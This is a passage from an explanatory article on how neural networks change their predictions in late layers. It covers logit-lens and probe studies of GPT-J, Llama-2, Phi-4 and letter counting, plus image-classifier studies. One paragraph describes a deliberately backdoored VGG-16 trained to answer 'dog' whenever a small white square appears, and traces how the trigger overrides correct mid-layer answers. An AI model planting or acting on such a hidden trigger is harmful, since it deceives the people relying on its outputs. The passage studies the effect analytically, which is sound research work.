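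With true examples, GPT-J is almost as accurate at layer 16 as at the final layer, which supports the idea that the model reaches a near-final prediction a little past the midpoint. With false examples, its accuracy falls by about ten points after layer 16. So at least a tenth of the texts must go from right to wrong by this measure, and more if others go from wrong to right.

The early answers, though, are only moderately better than random guessing, with 47.7% accuracy against up to about 40% for guessing on this mix of tasks. At layer 16, accuracy is already 16 points lower with false examples than with true ones, more than half of the 28-point gap at the final layer, so the false examples affect the early answers too.

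It's also debatable whether the late layers make a mistake. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly predicted the swapped label as the number of false examples grew, rather than making random errors. GPT-J was trained to continue text plausibly. If a prompt labels every vegetable "sport", the most plausible label for the next vegetable is "sport". The late layers may therefore improve next-token prediction while lowering accuracy on the task.

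The middle layers seem to rely more on the labels' ordinary meanings. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one sentiment dataset, early stopping no longer gave better than random accuracy with false examples. Prompt wording also mattered, since accuracy on that dataset with false examples rose and then fell across the layers in 10 of 15 prompt formats.

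### Five attention heads in GPT-J

Since removing late attention helped GPT-J about as much as removing whole layers, Halawi and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible. (Heads are the parallel units of an attention step, each of which fetches information from other positions in its own way.) They suspected heads that find earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. To measure this, let $a_i$ be the attention a head pays to the label of example $i$ while the model processes the new item, and $m$ the number of possible labels:

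$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} a_i$$

In a toy task with plants, sports and animals, an attention head with a high score attends from "beet" back to the false label "sport" that follows each of "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". Such heads start to appear around the layers where the two conditions diverge.

Setting the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples on average across the 14 datasets. Accuracy with true examples fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap. In the toy task, the five highest-scoring heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of heads, this difference averaged −0.04.

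This is good causal evidence, especially because the researchers chose the heads on the toy task and tested them on other data. It leaves about three fifths of the gap unexplained. Other components may contribute, or zeroing a head may itself do some damage by producing hidden states that later layers don't normally receive. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing each head's output with its average instead.

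The pattern probably isn't an artifact of the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues also found it with the tuned lens, including in BLOOM, where the logit lens fails.

### An answer that gives way to a blank

The family stories in Curth and colleagues' study produced an even larger drop in accuracy, without any false examples. On stories that chain ten relationships, the accuracy of Phi-4-Reasoning's readout peaked at 50% in the middle layers but fell to 10% at the last layer, so at least 40% of these stories must have lost a correct answer.

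The last layer often ranked a blank line of underscores above every family word. Curth and colleagues attribute this partly to the prompts, which lacked the format used in the model's later training. The model may therefore have been starting a fill-in-the-blank exercise without switching to a different relative. Ranking only the family words would help distinguish a changed answer from a changed format.

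Almost all the models showed a weaker version of the effect. The total probability of the family words dipped in the final layers, and the distribution became more spread out. A late fall in the leading answer's probability can therefore be a correction for overconfidence, without another answer taking the lead.

### Counting letters

Letter counting seems to be a clearer case of a model losing a correct answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with two to nine billion parameters, on prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost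 evenly.

Linear probes did much better, recovering the number of letters with over 80% accuracy at most layers when applied to the last token of the word. None of the test words appeared in the probes' training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The probes could also recover the count when the model's own answer was wrong.

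Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers suppress the correct count. They used the logit lens on prompts that the model answered incorrectly and measured how far the model's eventual answer was ahead of the correct one:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward step in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9, and its feed-forward step by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward step accounted for nearly all of the late widening, at about 7.5 points.

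But the gap can widen without suppression. Suppose "1" and "2" each have a probability of 1% at a middle layer, and the output gives 50% to "1" and 30% to "2". If "2" is correct, the gap has grown from 0 to 20 points even though the correct answer has become thirty times as likely. Some widening is almost inevitable because of how the prompts were selected: the model's answer must end up ahead of the correct one, and neither has much probability at the start. A real reversal would require the correct answer to take the lead at some layer and then lose it.

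Qwen's constant preference for "1" suggests another explanation. Its late layers may favour "1" on every prompt, like the constant bias Belrose and colleagues corrected for in the logit lens. One could test this on prompts where "1" is correct. If the same components raise "1" there too, they don't specifically counteract the correct count.

The patching evidence is also limited. Datta and colleagues ran the model on a prompt with a different word or letter, then restored one component's output from the original prompt. For one head in layer 32 of Qwen2.5-3B, which they describe as the final layer, this moved the result 10 to 15% further from the original answer. But they used only pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the original prompt. The test therefore shows that the head can push against an answer the model already favoured, but not that it causes the errors in the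 logit-lens analysis. A more direct test would be to remove the suspected components and check whether accuracy rises, as Halawi and colleagues did.

The probes show that the count is available, but the models may never turn it into a prediction. Similarly, the network that counted black squares did not use the count in its class token until the final layers.

### The English word before the Chinese one

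Sometimes the early answer is a different word with the same meaning. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 prompts in languages other than English. For one task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" for the model to translate. The final prediction is the Chinese word for "flower", but at intermediate layers the logit lens returns the English word.

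The researchers tested the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and also asked the models to repeat words and to fill gaps in sentences. They used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so the probabilities of both versions were easy to read off. In the 80-layer model, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

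| Layers | Relative depth at the end | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.50 | Nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary |
| 41–70 | 0.88 | Concentrated, with the English word ahead |
| 71–80 | 1.00 | Concentrated, with the Chinese word ahead |

This model is still far from its final prediction at layer 60 if judged by top-choice agreement, but it has been close since shortly after the midpoint if any word for "flower" counts. Which measure matters depends on whether the question is about the token or the meaning.

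Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it could learn to translate "flower" into Chinese itself, which could hide the English phase entirely.

### Does Llama-2 think in English?

The main dispute over these results is whether the model works in English and translates at the end. A news report quoted by Wendler and colleagues claims that it does. Wendler and colleagues favour the view that the middle layers represent concepts that aren't words in any language but lie closer to English words because about 90% of the training data is English.

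An invented example shows how the lens could return an English word from a state with no language in it. Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates, one for the concept "flower" and one for language, and that the output head has the row (8, −4) for the English word and (6, 4) for the Chinese one. A middle-layer state of (1, 0) contains the concept but no language:

$$\text{English: } 8\cdot 1 - 4\cdot 0 = 8 \qquad \text{Chinese: } 6\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 0 = 6$$

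The lens makes the English word about seven times as likely as the Chinese word ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). If the late layers then change the state to (1, 0.5), the scores become 6 for the English word and 8 for the Chinese word, so the Chinese word is now more likely by the same factor. The state contained the concept throughout, and no layer translated anything from English.

To support this reading, Wendler and colleagues measured how much of a hidden state points in directions that the output head uses. They call this token energy:

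$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\,\lVert \hat W h\rVert^2 / \lVert h\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{N^2}\,\lVert \hat W \hat W^{\top}\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\hat W$ is the output head with each row scaled to length 1, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors, and the denominator is the same average among the token vectors. In the 70-billion-parameter model, $E$ stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the Chinese word replaced the English one. During the English phase, most of the hidden state therefore lies in directions that have little effect on the readout. That part of the state could contain the target language, among other things.

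Low token energy is consistent with a concept but doesn't prove that there is one, since a model that used the English word could also keep other information in those directions. English words with two meanings would be a good test. If Llama-2 translated the French "printemps" (the season) into Chinese through the English word "spring", it should sometimes produce the Chinese word for a metal spring. If it used a concept of the season, this mistake should be rare. Another test would be to remove the direction for the English word from the middle layers and see whether the Chinese answer gets worse.

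The English phase also depends on the task and the vocabulary. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese version rose alongside that of the English version or even faster. For German, French and Russian words, the English version still came first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The researchers suspect that the English phase shrinks when the vocabulary has a token for the whole word. They also found initial evidence of the same pattern in Mistral-7B.

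### Image classifiers that are right too early

The term "overthinking" in the title of the study of false examples comes from work on images. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) used it in *Shallow-Deep Networks* to describe networks that can classify an image correctly before their last layer, whether or not the final prediction is correct. They studied four convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier that passes small filters over the picture and has no class token. The layers of such a network produce outputs of different shapes, so the final head can't process them all directly. The researchers instead attached six small classifiers at points between 15% and 90% of the total computation and trained them without changing the original network.

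The main example is VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. The network misclassified 41% of the test images. For 16% of all test images, or about two fifths of the errors, at least one early classifier was right and the final prediction was wrong. Depending on the network and dataset, up to 50% of the errors had a correct earlier answer.

For 53% of the images, at least one of the first three classifiers was right, within the first 45% of the computation. For 10% of all images, at least one of these three was right but the final prediction was wrong. So when at least one of these classifiers was right, the network still got the image wrong about one time in five.

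Counting the images with an early correct answer and a final error overstates how often the network replaces a clear answer. The six early classifiers give six extra guesses, and on an ambiguous image one of them may be right only because the guesses vary. On the counted images, the correct early predictions had an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. Kaya and colleagues found that only 46 of 4,135 errors were on images that the first classifier alone got right. Like any trained probe, an early classifier may also use information in a way that the original network doesn't.

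A deliberately sabotaged network shows a much clearer reversal. Kaya and colleagues examined a VGG-16 trained to answer "dog" whenever a picture had a small white square in the corner. On pictures with the square, the fourth early classifier was right 87% of the time. Accuracy then dropped to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the output. The network therefore replaced a correct answer at the fourth classifier with a wrong one at the output for at least three quarters of these pictures. Letting the network stop as soon as a prediction reached a probability of 0.8 raised accuracy to 84%.

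The square affects the prediction much as the false labels do in GPT-J. In both cases, the middle layers still respond largely to the ordinary content, and the square or the labels override that response in later layers.

### Predicting errors from the last layers

If errors often follow late changes, an unstable readout should warn of a wrong prediction. Beigelman and Freiman (2026), in *LogitDynamics*, tested this on ViT-Large, a vision transformer. They trained a separate linear head on the class token at each layer and recorded the scores of the final prediction and its strongest competitors over the last several layers. They added measures of stability, including how often the top class $c_l$ changes from one readout to the next. For the last $n$ layers plus the final output, this is

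$$\text{Switch rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[c_l \neq c_{l+1}\big]$$

Another measure, "commitment depth", is the saturation layer counted within the same stretch of layers. A linear classifier used all these measures to predict whether the network's answer was wrong.

They used the area under the precision–recall curve to score how well the predictions ranked the images by risk of error. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of images that the network gets wrong.

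| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on a hidden state | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Top scores at the output only | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The final scores already contain most of the information that predicts an error. Adding the earlier layers improves the prediction a little on ImageNet and not at all on Places365. The gain on CIFAR-100 is uncertain because the test set contains only about 100 errors.

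The stability measures contributed even less. Adding them to the layer-by-layer scores lowered the result by 0.011 on average when training and test images came from the same dataset, and raised it by 0.016 when they came from different datasets. Changes of the top class may still matter, because the layer-by-layer scores already contain much of the same information. For example, if a competitor outscores the final prediction at layer 22, the top class at that layer must differ from the final prediction.

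The separate heads may also rank different classes first because of noise in their training, rather than anything in the network. With the paper's default split, each ImageNet head was trained on about 34 images per class.

### How common are reversals?

Beigelman and Freiman use the switch rate to predict errors but don't report its average, so their results don't show how often ViT-Large changes its top class. The 16% from VGG-16 is a direct count of correct answers that were later replaced by wrong ones, but it comes from a convolutional network and depends on six trained classifiers.

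For language models, the drops in accuracy give only minimum rates of reversal, and only on unusual prompts. These minimums are about 10% of texts for GPT-J with false labels and 40% of the longest family stories for Phi-4-Reasoning. With true labels, GPT-J's accuracy rises slightly after layer 16, so any correct answers lost are outnumbered by those gained. These figures don't apply to ordinary text and can't show whether reversals are more common in language or in vision. A fair comparison would follow each input separately in both kinds of model and count how often a layer's top choice has a high probability, say over 50%, but differs from the final prediction. Unlike a drop in accuracy, this count would include changes from one wrong answer to another.
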